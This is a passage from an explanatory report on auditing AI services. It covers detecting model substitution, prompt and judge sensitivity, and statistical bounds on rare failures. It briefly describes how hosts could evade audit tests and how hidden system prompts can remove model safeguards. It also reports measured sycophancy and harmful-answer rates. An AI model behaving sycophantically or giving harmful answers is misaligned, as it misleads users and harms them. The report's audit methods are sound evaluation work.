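| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months (gemini-2.0-flash) |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date found (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No withdrawal yet (Claude Fable 5.1) |

None of these periods is close to a year, and OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. The promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model, although large customers may negotiate terms that are not public.

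Suppose that on 14 September 2026 an employer commissioned an audit of a hiring tool built on gpt-4.1. The audit could serve as evidence until September 2027, but OpenAI plans to shut the model down on 14 January 2027. The employer would then have to move to another model with eight months left on the audit. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, not only when the old one expires, and recommends that every response include the model version that produced it.

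### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

An auditor may also suspect that a service is running a different model from the one it advertises. Many companies host open-weight models that others developed, and resellers pass requests on to other companies. A host can save money by using a smaller model or by quantizing the advertised one, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier audit by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the developer's released weights.

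Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models often named their family or developer correctly, but reliably answered fewer than 5% of questions about their size or quantization. A system prompt could also make a model give a false name. Benchmark scores are not much better, since Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%.

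A more careful method is a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, then measures how alike the answers are. In the version that Cai and colleagues tested, the similarity *k* of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}_{\text{service}} + \bar{k}_{\text{trusted}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{between}}$$

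The first term is the average similarity between two answers from the service, and the second is the same average for two answers from the trusted copy. The last term uses pairs with one answer from each. If both sources run the same model in the same way, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. To decide whether a larger value could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

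This needs nothing from the service but its text, but a host can defeat it by using the cheaper model only some of the time. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version, the test in Cai and colleagues' experiment flagged the service no more often than it would flag one that never substituted. Trivial differences can also trigger the test. It flagged one host of a Mistral model in every trial because the host's software dropped a space at the start of each answer, according to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025). With the space restored, it flagged the host in 21% of trials.

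Zhu and colleagues' own test requires only one answer from the service per prompt. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the model, then uses the copy to score all 101 answers by how far down its list of likely tokens each chosen token was. These scores determine where the service's answer ranks among the local ones. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. A single answer could be more surprising than 97 of the local ones by chance, but if this happens on a fifth of the prompts, the service is almost certainly running a different model.

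The prompts can be ordinary user questions, which makes it harder for a host to recognise an audit and switch to the genuine model. The test reliably caught hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safeguards. It was less reliable at detecting quantized models. When the share of answers replaced with a quantized model's answers ranged from none to all, the test detected 4-bit versions an average of 39% to 64% of the time, depending on the model, but 8-bit versions only 5% to 13% of the time. The test allows a 5% false-alarm rate, so the lowest of these figures is no better than chance.

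Both tests assume that an honest host runs the model exactly as the auditor does. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest hosts choose different temperatures, add default system prompts and discourage repetition differently, usually without documenting it. When the researchers set the alarm thresholds high enough to tolerate such choices, neither the rank-based test nor the two-sample test, given 200 requests, ever detected a host that replaced 10% of its answers.

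Their alternative measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts the assumed temperature until the batch as a whole looks normal, and counts the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. But in one setting it never detected 10% substitution by an earlier release of the same model family. The developers of the winning method ran the comparison, so an independent repeat would be useful.

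### Tests that work on closed models

The rank-based test and API-TAIL both require the weights. For a closed model, an auditor has only the model's answers, and Bruckner shows that one-word answers may be enough. Language models strongly favour certain numbers when asked for a random one between 1 and 100. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53. Bruckner put ten such questions, on topics including numbers, colours and animals, to 165 models in four languages, and used the distribution of answers as a fingerprint of each model's behaviour.

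To check a service, the auditor compares its distribution with one from a trusted source and rejects the service if the difference exceeds a set threshold. With all forty combinations of question and language, and the threshold set to make both kinds of error equally common, the test rejected about 7.3% of genuine models and accepted about 7.3% of impostors. A cheaper version with 240 one-word answers had an error rate of 9.5% and cost at most a few cents. These rates are low enough for deciding which services to investigate, but too high for accusing a company of fraud.

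Differences between honest hosts are a problem here too. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of services that claimed to run the same model, and in ten pairs the two services differed more than some pairs of different models do. Quantization that the developer permits, or a recent update, could explain these differences without deception. The method also excludes models that always reason before answering, because their one-word answers come from a longer hidden process.

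Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, instead use questions about obscure facts that one model answers the same way every time but other models often answer differently. A wrong answer is as useful as a right one if the model repeats it. Across 16 commercial services, the method caught all 155 substitutions that a host might plausibly make to save money or effort, and it raised no false alarms in 16 control runs. In a field test of resellers, 7 of 28 services were inconsistent with the official version. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the initial work of finding the questions.

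Both methods need a reference that the auditor trusts, and for a closed model the only possible reference is the developer's own service. An auditor can therefore use the methods to catch a dishonest reseller, but not to check the developer independently. The auditor can save a fingerprint today and check the service against it next month. But Bruckner did not measure how much fingerprints drift over several months, so it is unclear how large a difference should cause concern.

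A developer that recognised the test questions could also adjust a new configuration to answer them as before. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some of the questions so that others can repeat the check, while keeping the rest secret and changing them regularly. If the answers to the public questions stay the same while the answers to the secret ones change, the auditor has reason to suspect that the developer tuned the service to pass.

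### Checking probabilities and random draws

Two models can give a word quite different probabilities and still both choose it, so comparing their text can miss differences between them. Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible tokens. If the auditor has the weights, a local copy should produce nearly the same values for the same text as long as the service is running the same model. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest of the software checks they examined, sensitive enough to reveal quantization or a small change of version. But the values also vary slightly with hardware and software, so the auditor has to allow for small differences. A company can also block the check by not returning log-probabilities, and four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 did not offer them.

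Karvonen and colleagues got similar precision from text alone by controlling the random draws. Many programs choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the candidate with the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can recreate those random numbers.

In the screening example, the scores were 2 for "shortlist", 1 for "reject" and 0 for "unsure". Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the seed gives the random numbers 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3. The totals are then 2.2, 2.5 and −0.3, so an honest service should return "reject". The auditor measures how far the returned token falls short of the highest total:

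$$\delta = \max_i\,(z_i + T g_i) - (z_{\text{returned}} + T g_{\text{returned}})$$

Here *z* is a token's score, *g* its random number and *T* the temperature. The gap is 0 if the service returned "reject", 0.3 if it returned "shortlist" and 2.8 if it returned "unsure". Harmless rounding differences from batching might explain an occasional very small gap, but not many gaps or large ones. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range that honest set-ups produce.

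In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished a 4-bit version from the genuine model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed a few thousand tokens to detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3-30B, the same change was harder to detect when the auditor and the service used different GPUs, because answers generated with the correct settings then varied more.

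The auditor needs the weights and a trusted program to run them, and must know the seed and how the service draws its tokens. At a temperature of zero there are no random draws, so anyone can already use the method on hosts of open-weight models without the host's help. If the host shares its seeds, the auditor can check ordinary answers after the fact, and the host cannot know in advance which ones will be checked. An outsider cannot use the method on a closed model because they have no copy of the weights to compare with.

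### Proof from the hardware

A company could let outsiders verify a closed model without revealing its weights. Some recent processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator cannot secretly alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware records a hash of the software and weights loaded when the program starts, then signs a report containing the hash with a key that the operator can't forge. An auditor could note the hash when testing the model and later check whether the service still reported the same one. A match would show that the software and weights loaded were the same.

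The protection need not slow a service much. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one H100 GPU with 64 requests at a time. The server produced 971 tokens per second without the protection and 943 with it, a loss of about 3%. With a single request, the loss was 15%. Cryptographic proofs, which would establish the same thing without trusting the hardware, are still far slower. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) estimate that full proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights, and propose checking only a sample of the computation.

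Attestation works only if the company takes part. It needs suitable hardware, a way to manage the keys, and serving software that outsiders can inspect, since a hash of unknown software proves little. It also moves the auditor's trust to the chip maker. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that it offers no protection if the company controls the whole attestation system.

Even with a perfect attestation system, the auditor would have to decide which changes require a new audit. Any change to the attested configuration produces a new report, whether the company has replaced the model or installed a minor software update. A service that changed as often as the ones in the fingerprint survey would produce many new reports.

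## How far does the verdict depend on how the model is asked and scored?

Even if an auditor could prove that two tests reached the same configuration, their results might differ because their prompts made the same request in different ways. Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers or scores when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. It can occur without random draws or a change to the service, because the same weights receive different input tokens.

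An auditor of the screening service has to choose how to word the request, such as "Should we interview this person?" or "Is this applicant worth an interview?", and how to lay it out, including labels, spacing and capital letters. The auditor also chooses an answer format, such as A or B or a written recommendation, and a rule for scoring the answers. The wording, layout and answer format can all change what the model writes. The scoring rule only changes how the auditor counts it, so if a finding changes because of the scoring rule alone, the model has not behaved differently.

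### Changing only the layout

Much of the concern about prompt sensitivity goes back to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines a small grammar of prompt layouts, in which each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a space for the text. Separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options can vary, but the words stay the same, so a prompt that lists its options as (A) and (B) counts as equivalent to one that uses [A] and [B].

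Running every layout on every question would cost too much, so their program, FormatSpread, draws some layouts at random and tries them on small batches of questions. It spends half of its budget looking for the best layout and half looking for the worst, and it gives more questions to the layouts that look most promising for each search. The result is the spread:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D)$$

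Here *m* is the accuracy, *p* a layout and *D* the set of questions.

Across 53 tasks, each tested with ten layouts, the median spread in scores was 7.5 percentage points. The most quoted figure is the largest, 76 points on one task with LLaMA-2-13B. Layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, the other had about a 14% chance of leading by at least two points in a different layout.

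These models are now several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The spread is also hard to compare between studies, because it tends to grow with the number of layouts tried, as each new one can set a new maximum or minimum. But Sclar and colleagues also concluded that researchers should report a range of results over plausible layouts instead of a single score, and that advice has held up well.

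### Changing the words or the sentence structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 newer models on three benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, SQuAD requires a phrase from a given passage as the answer, and AMEGA requires free-text answers about medical cases. A language model rewrote each benchmark twice, once replacing words with synonyms and once keeping the words but changing the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. The table shows the average drop in score.

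| Benchmark | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, percentage points) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the right answer, points out of 100) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on abstract linguistic competence. That conclusion requires the synonyms they substituted to preserve the meaning, and their own example casts doubt on this. An MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. Their substitutions changed the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities" and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit".

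"Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, so replacing it with the new phrase might well make a psychology student hesitate too. The rewriting model was instructed to preserve specialist terms but didn't do so here, and the paper reports no human check of the rewritten questions.

Two patterns in the results fit the suspicion that rewording damaged some questions. On SQuAD, where the rewriting model had to leave the answer phrase in the passage untouched, synonyms lowered scores only slightly more than changes of structure did. On MMLU, the stronger models lost more. GPT-OSS-120B fell by 9.7 points from 86.1%, while Llama-3.2-1B, which was close to guessing at 25.7%, fell by only 0.9. A model that can recognize a theory by its name will lose more when rewording removes that name. Neither pattern is proof, but the 7.72-point drop probably overstates the effect of harmless rewording.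 The 1.64-point drop is a safer guide because the technical terms stayed in place.

Even the synonyms hardly changed the order of the models on MMLU, so an auditor could have used either version to rank them. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, of which only two or three swapped places. The order was less stable on SQuAD, where changing the sentence structure gave a tau of 0.87, or about 16 swapped pairs. Absolute scores on MMLU depended more on the version than the ranking did. Llama-3.3-70B would have passed a threshold of 80% on the original questions, with 80.4%, but missed it by nearly nine points on the version with synonyms.

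### When the scoring rule causes the variation

Suppose an auditor counts an answer as positive only if its first word is "shortlist". One prompt produces "Shortlist", and a reworded one produces "I would shortlist this applicant". The model has made the same decision twice, but the rule counts the second answer as a rejection.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity is of this kind. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each, and scored the results in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method compares the probabilities the model gives to the options, without letting it write an answer. The other method used an LLM judge, a language model that was given the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response, and decided whether the response matched the correct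 answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the traditional method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

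A language model isn't always needed to judge the answers. For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues instead used conventional software that can tell when two expressions are equivalent, and the rankings were about as consistent (0.959, against 0.965 with the language model as judge). The improvement in consistency seems to come from recognising a correct answer in whatever form it appears.

Some real sensitivity remained. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators also checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The twelve answers were all right or all wrong for 86% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, but for only 52% on GPQA and 73% across all six benchmarks. So for about a quarter of the questions, at least one template changed whether the model was right, even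 where the average score barely moved.

### Changing the judge's instructions

An LLM judge also reads a prompt, so its verdicts can depend on how that prompt is worded. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had six models each answer 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same answers with twelve prompts that all used the same definition of harm.

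DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for the same answers, depending on the prompt given to the judge. The prompt with the lowest rate gave the judge an expert persona and told it to assess each claim in the answer separately, while the prompt with the highest rate used no persona and asked for a single overall assessment. Rewording alone, with the structure and persona held fixed, still moved the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. In that case, one prompt addressed the judge as an "expert in AI safety assessment" and another as a "seasoned content safety specialist", among other differences in phrasing.

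The size of the effect varied widely. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points across the twelve prompts. The rate for copyright requests moved by 39.6 points, probably because people also disagree about when a paraphrase of a protected text does harm. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, and chemical and biological weapons moved by 4.3. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model and MiniMax M2 as the safest under nearly every prompt, but the order of the models in between often depended on the judge's instructions. Zhang had no human labels for the disputed answers, so the study can't establish which prompt was right.

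When a prompt was reworded, language models scored the same material less consistently than people did in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote five versions of each judge prompt, which human reviewers rated as asking for nearly the same task. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 for repeated runs of one version. Across the different versions, it was 0.80 for human annotators and averaged 0.40 for language models in the paper's main table, though the paper's text describes a fall to 0.24.

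Language models were much more consistent when they judged whether an answer followed from a given source (0.69) than when they judged the general quality of a conversation (0.26). This helps explain why swapping a Gemini judge for a GPT judge made almost no difference in Hua and colleagues' tests, where the judges were given the correct answer and only had to recognise it. But even with a reference answer, judges in Subasic and colleagues' tests reached only 0.47 when they graded answers from 1 to 5. Asking for a plain yes or no might leave less room for disagreement.

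An auditor who uses a judge should therefore publish its exact prompt and check a sample of its verdicts against human ones. Combining several versions of the prompt also helps, but five versions take five times as much compute as one. Subasic and colleagues combined versions selectively and kept 86% of the gain in robustness with about twice the compute of a single prompt.

### Multiple choice or free text

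Many safety benchmarks are multiple-choice, but real users mostly ask open questions. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked five models 220 matched questions in both formats. Some tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. Others came from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and from BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes. Questions about AI facts and from MMLU served as comparisons. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers.

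| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| AI facts | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Changing the format raises some scores and lowers others, so no single correction would convert scores from one format to the other. A list of options might help a model recognise a fact it couldn't have recalled, which would explain the MMLU result. On a sycophancy question, the list also shows the agreeable answer, which may make it easier to choose. Gringras mentions both explanations but did not test them.

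The test format also changed which model resisted sycophancy most often. GPT-5.2 led in multiple-choice form, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus led in open-ended form, with 75.0% against 60.0%.

These differences can't be attributed entirely to the models. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, but an LLM judge scored the open-ended ones, so each comparison changes both the format and the scoring rule. Three of the 50 MMLU questions also still referred to a list of options that had been removed when they were converted to the open-ended format. Excluding those three reduced the advantage of multiple choice from 8.8 to 6.0 points when the models answered directly.

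Simpler scoring software might have made matters worse. In a test of whether models refuse requests appropriately, Gringras compared the LLM judge with a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. The two agreed poorly over 11,622 responses, with a kappa of 0.35, and the program would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. In a separate part of the study, a faulty text-matching rule produced a false gap of 48 points. Reading the raw answers next to their scores exposed the error, and any auditor can do that for a small sample.

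### Scaffolds that change the question

Developers often run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that splits tasks, adds prompts or calls tools. Gringras' main experiment tested whether scaffolds change a model's safety scores. Six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations.

Two of the scaffolds hardly mattered on average. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. Each lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 points. The third, called map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%. It works in three stages:

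1. The model divides the question into smaller questions.
2. Separate calls to the same model, known as workers, each answer one of the smaller questions without seeing the original.
3. A final call receives the original question and the workers' answers, and chooses a response.

The first stage was the weak point because it usually dropped the multiple-choice options. In a sample of 150 runs, 75 of the original questions contained recognisable options, but almost none of the workers' prompts did (0 of 150 for the first worker, 3 of 148 for the second and 5 of 125 for the third). The workers were therefore usually answering open-ended questions, and the final call had to match their answers to options they hadn't seen.

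To check this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and repeated 200 questions with five models. Opus 4.6 had answered 189 of them safely or correctly without a scaffold and 157 with map-reduce. The number was 186 with map-reduce once the options were restored. Four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, but Llama 4 recovered nothing. Missing options seem to explain much of the drop for most models, although the new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so restoring them was not the only change.

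The 7.3-point average also hides large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce had almost no effect overall because Opus 4.6 got 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 got 18.8 points better, so an auditor who saw only the average would miss both changes.

The instructions inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure. In a follow-up, Gringras sent BBQ questions through chains of four calls that differed only in how strongly they told the model to look for bias. The mildest instructions changed accuracy by less than four points for every model. The strongest lowered it for all six, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and by 22 for Mistral Large 2. Models increasingly answered that they couldn't tell, even when the passage contained the answer. A similar instruction in a hiring tool might make the model answer "unsure" when the decision should be clear.

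Gringras also estimated how reliable a single combined safety score would be, on a scale where 0 means that differences in the score reflect no consistent differences between the models and 1 means that they reflect nothing else. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879, which covers almost everything from useless to very good. The estimate therefore doesn't prove that safety scores are unreliable, but the uncertainty about their reliability is reason enough not to approve or reject a model based on one such score.

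### What the operator tells the model

A system prompt can shift a result more than any of these changes. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse research questions about protein design, from harmless questions to ones about dangerous toxins. In one experiment they asked five models 36 questions, five times each, under four system prompts. Three were permissive or neutral. The fourth told the model to decline anything that might help someone develop harmful biological agents, and ended with "When in doubt, refuse."

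Amazon Nova Pro refused none of the questions under the first three system prompts and 86.7% of them under the fourth. Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94.4% and 100% under each of the four. The fourth prompt asks for different behavior and Nova Pro largely complied, so its change isn't prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. But operators choose their own system prompts, so a finding that Nova Pro never refuses such questions would be true of some services built on it and badly wrong about others.

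Anthropic's service marked most of Opus's refusals as filtered content, which suggests that Opus's results were stable because a separate filter blocked the requests regardless of the system prompt. An auditor who tested only this service would be measuring the filter and would learn little about how the weights behave without it.

The refusal rate for DeepSeek R1 depended on what counted as a refusal. If refusals included answers that the judges had labelled "non-responsive", R1 refused 93.3% of the questions with no system prompt and 77.2% with the strict one, so the strict prompt appeared to reduce refusals. When Weidener and colleagues looked at the answers, they found that one of the three judges had given this label to long, substantive technical responses. Without that category, the rates were 15.0% and 31.1%, so the strict prompt increased refusals, as one would expect.

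### Testing many wordings

The obvious remedy is to run a test with many prompts and report all the results. Suppose that two models, A and B, each assess the same 200 résumés, for which experts have agreed on the right decision. The auditor uses five wordings of the request and gets these invented accuracies:

| Wording | Model A | Model B | A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 80% | +4 |
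| 2 | 79% | 82% | −3 |
| 3 | 86% | 81% | +5 |
| 4 | 77% | 80% | −3 |
| 5 | 84% | 82% | +2 |
| Average | 82% | 81% | +1 |

An auditor who happened to use the third wording would report that A was clearly better, and one who used the second would report the opposite. If two auditors each picked a different wording at random, they would disagree about the better model six times out of ten. The average favours A by one point, but the lead varies from −3 to +5, so five wordings are too few to establish that A is better in general. (The margin of error also depends on the number of résumés.)

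The full table supports a different finding, because Model B stays between 80% and 82% whatever the wording, while A ranges from 77% to 86%. An employer whose recruiters all write their own prompts might prefer B, but one that always uses the third wording should choose A, because A's weakness with other wordings would never affect its applicants. The auditor should therefore take the wordings from prompts that people will use, and check that they all mean the same thing.

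Reporting only the best wording would hide all of this, and the best wording is hard to identify. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 prompts on each of three small open models, using five random samples of questions. Even with 200 questions per sample, the prompt that won most often came first in only one to three of the five samples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The weakest prompts were easy to identify, but the order of the good ones kept changing. Du and colleagues ranked prompts rather than models, but their results suggest a similar caution for auditors, since a single winner may have come first because of the particular questions in the test.

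### Comparing the answers before and after a change

Sometimes an auditor wants to know whether one particular change makes any difference, such as a new sentence in the system prompt. Comparing one answer before with one answer after is not enough, because two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose comparing whole sets of answers. Their method requires only black-box access and has four steps:

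1. The auditor collects the same number of answers to the original prompt and to the changed one.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and uses these lists to calculate how similar any two answers are.
3. The auditor compares the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between original and new answers. If the change had no effect, the two sets of similarities should look alike.
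4. The auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups, as in the two-sample test that compares a service with a trusted copy, to see whether chance could explain the difference.

With *B* shuffles, of which *c* produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}$$

If 14 of 999 shuffles produced a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value would be 15/1000, or 0.015. A difference that large would be unusual if changing the prompt had no effect. Answers should be collected by alternating between the two prompts, because a change in the service halfway through could otherwise look like an effect of the prompt.

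The test can detect only differences that appear in the similarity scores. An embedding might place "I recommend an interview" close to "I do not recommend an interview" because the sentences share most of their words, and the test could then miss a reversed decision. Rauba and colleagues point out that a non-significant result does not show that the two sets of answers come from the same distribution. A significant result does not show that the change matters either, because a large enough sample would reveal even a slight shift in tone. For a one-word decision, it would be better to compare how often each prompt produces "shortlist". The method is more useful for long answers, where it is less obvious what to count.

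*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) extends the idea to single words. The paper's software replaces each word of a prompt in turn with words of similar meaning or use, collects new sets of answers, and highlights the words whose replacement changes the answers most. In one example, a request for legal advice, the answers depended mainly on the alleged crime, but in another they were sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

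An auditor could find a problem this way without having thought to look for it. But the method needs 12,000 calls to examine a single 200-word prompt, assuming three replacements for each word and 20 answers for each replacement. If an applicant's name turned out to matter in one résumé, the auditor would still have to test many others to learn how often it does.

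## How many tests does it take to rule out a rare failure?

Suppose an auditor sends the screening service 10,000 applications from people who clearly meet every requirement, and the service shortlists all of them. It could still reject such a person occasionally, because a rare failure may not appear in 10,000 tests. The auditor can't show that the failure rate is zero, but can calculate how high it might be.

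### The bound after a clean result

If each application has a probability *p* of causing a failure, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A service that fails once in 10,000 applications would pass 10,000 tests about 37% of the time, so a clean result does little to rule that rate out. A service that fails five times in 10,000 would pass only 0.7% of the time. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result that often is

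$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation comes from taking logarithms, since ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Medical researchers call it the "rule of three". After 10,000 clean tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.03%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk.

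Whether 0.03% is low enough depends on how many people use the system. The table applies the bound to a chatbot with 100 million uses a day.

| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 570,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 0.1 |

The last row is the one-in-a-billion target that *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses to show how quickly plain testing becomes impractical. All of these figures are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower limit after a clean result is always zero. This means 10,000 clean tests can't distinguish a perfect chatbot from one that fails 30,000 times a day.

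The first row matches the size of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result on that many prompts favors a lower harm rate over a higher one. A clean result is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. The same benchmark can therefore be adequate for common harms but nearly useless for rare ones.

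### Why ten repeats are not ten tests

The bound assumes independent tests, and ten answers to the same prompt may not be independent. Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 prompts ten times each and sees no failures. If answers to the same prompt always agree, as they would on a deterministic server at temperature zero, the repeats add no information and the bound is 0.3%. If every answer had the same chance of failing, whatever the prompt, the calls would count as 10,000 tests and the bound would be 0.03%.

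The right figure lies between the two, depending on how concentrated failures are in particular prompts. An auditor who has found no failures cannot measure that concentration, so a cautious auditor should report 0.3%.

Repeating a prompt does provide evidence about that prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

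A language model judged these answers, and its mistakes could explain some of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then after 10,000 samples per request, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's lower figure shows that the judge can't have made errors that often for every model, but the exact percentages are still somewhat uncertain.

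### The margin of error of an average

The difference between prompts and repeats also matters when an audit reports an average, such as the share of applicants a service shortlists. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variance of a score into two parts. One part comes from differences between prompts, and the other from differences between answers to the same prompt. With *n* prompts and *k* answers to each, the variance of the average is

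$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{nk}$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. Suppose the between-prompt variance is 0.15 and the within-prompt variance is 0.05, which is possible for a yes-or-no score that averages 72%.

| Test | Calls | Standard error (points) |
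|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts, once each | 500 | 2.0 |
| 500 prompts, ten times each | 5,000 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 prompts, once each | 5,000 | 0.6 |

Repeats shrink only the second term, so even unlimited repeats would leave the standard error for 500 prompts at 1.7 points. An auditor who ran the second test but treated its 5,000 answers as independent would report 0.6 points, about a third of the true figure.

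Repeating prompts helps more when the answers to each prompt vary a lot. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. The within-prompt variance is then twice the between-prompt variance, and sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average.

In this example, setting the temperature to zero would make the model always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. This would triple the between-prompt variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. The answers would look stable, but their average would be no more precise than one based on a single random answer per question.

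Repeating questions can also help when comparing models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that variation between repeated answers usually affected the comparison more than the choice of questions did. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out when their scores are compared.

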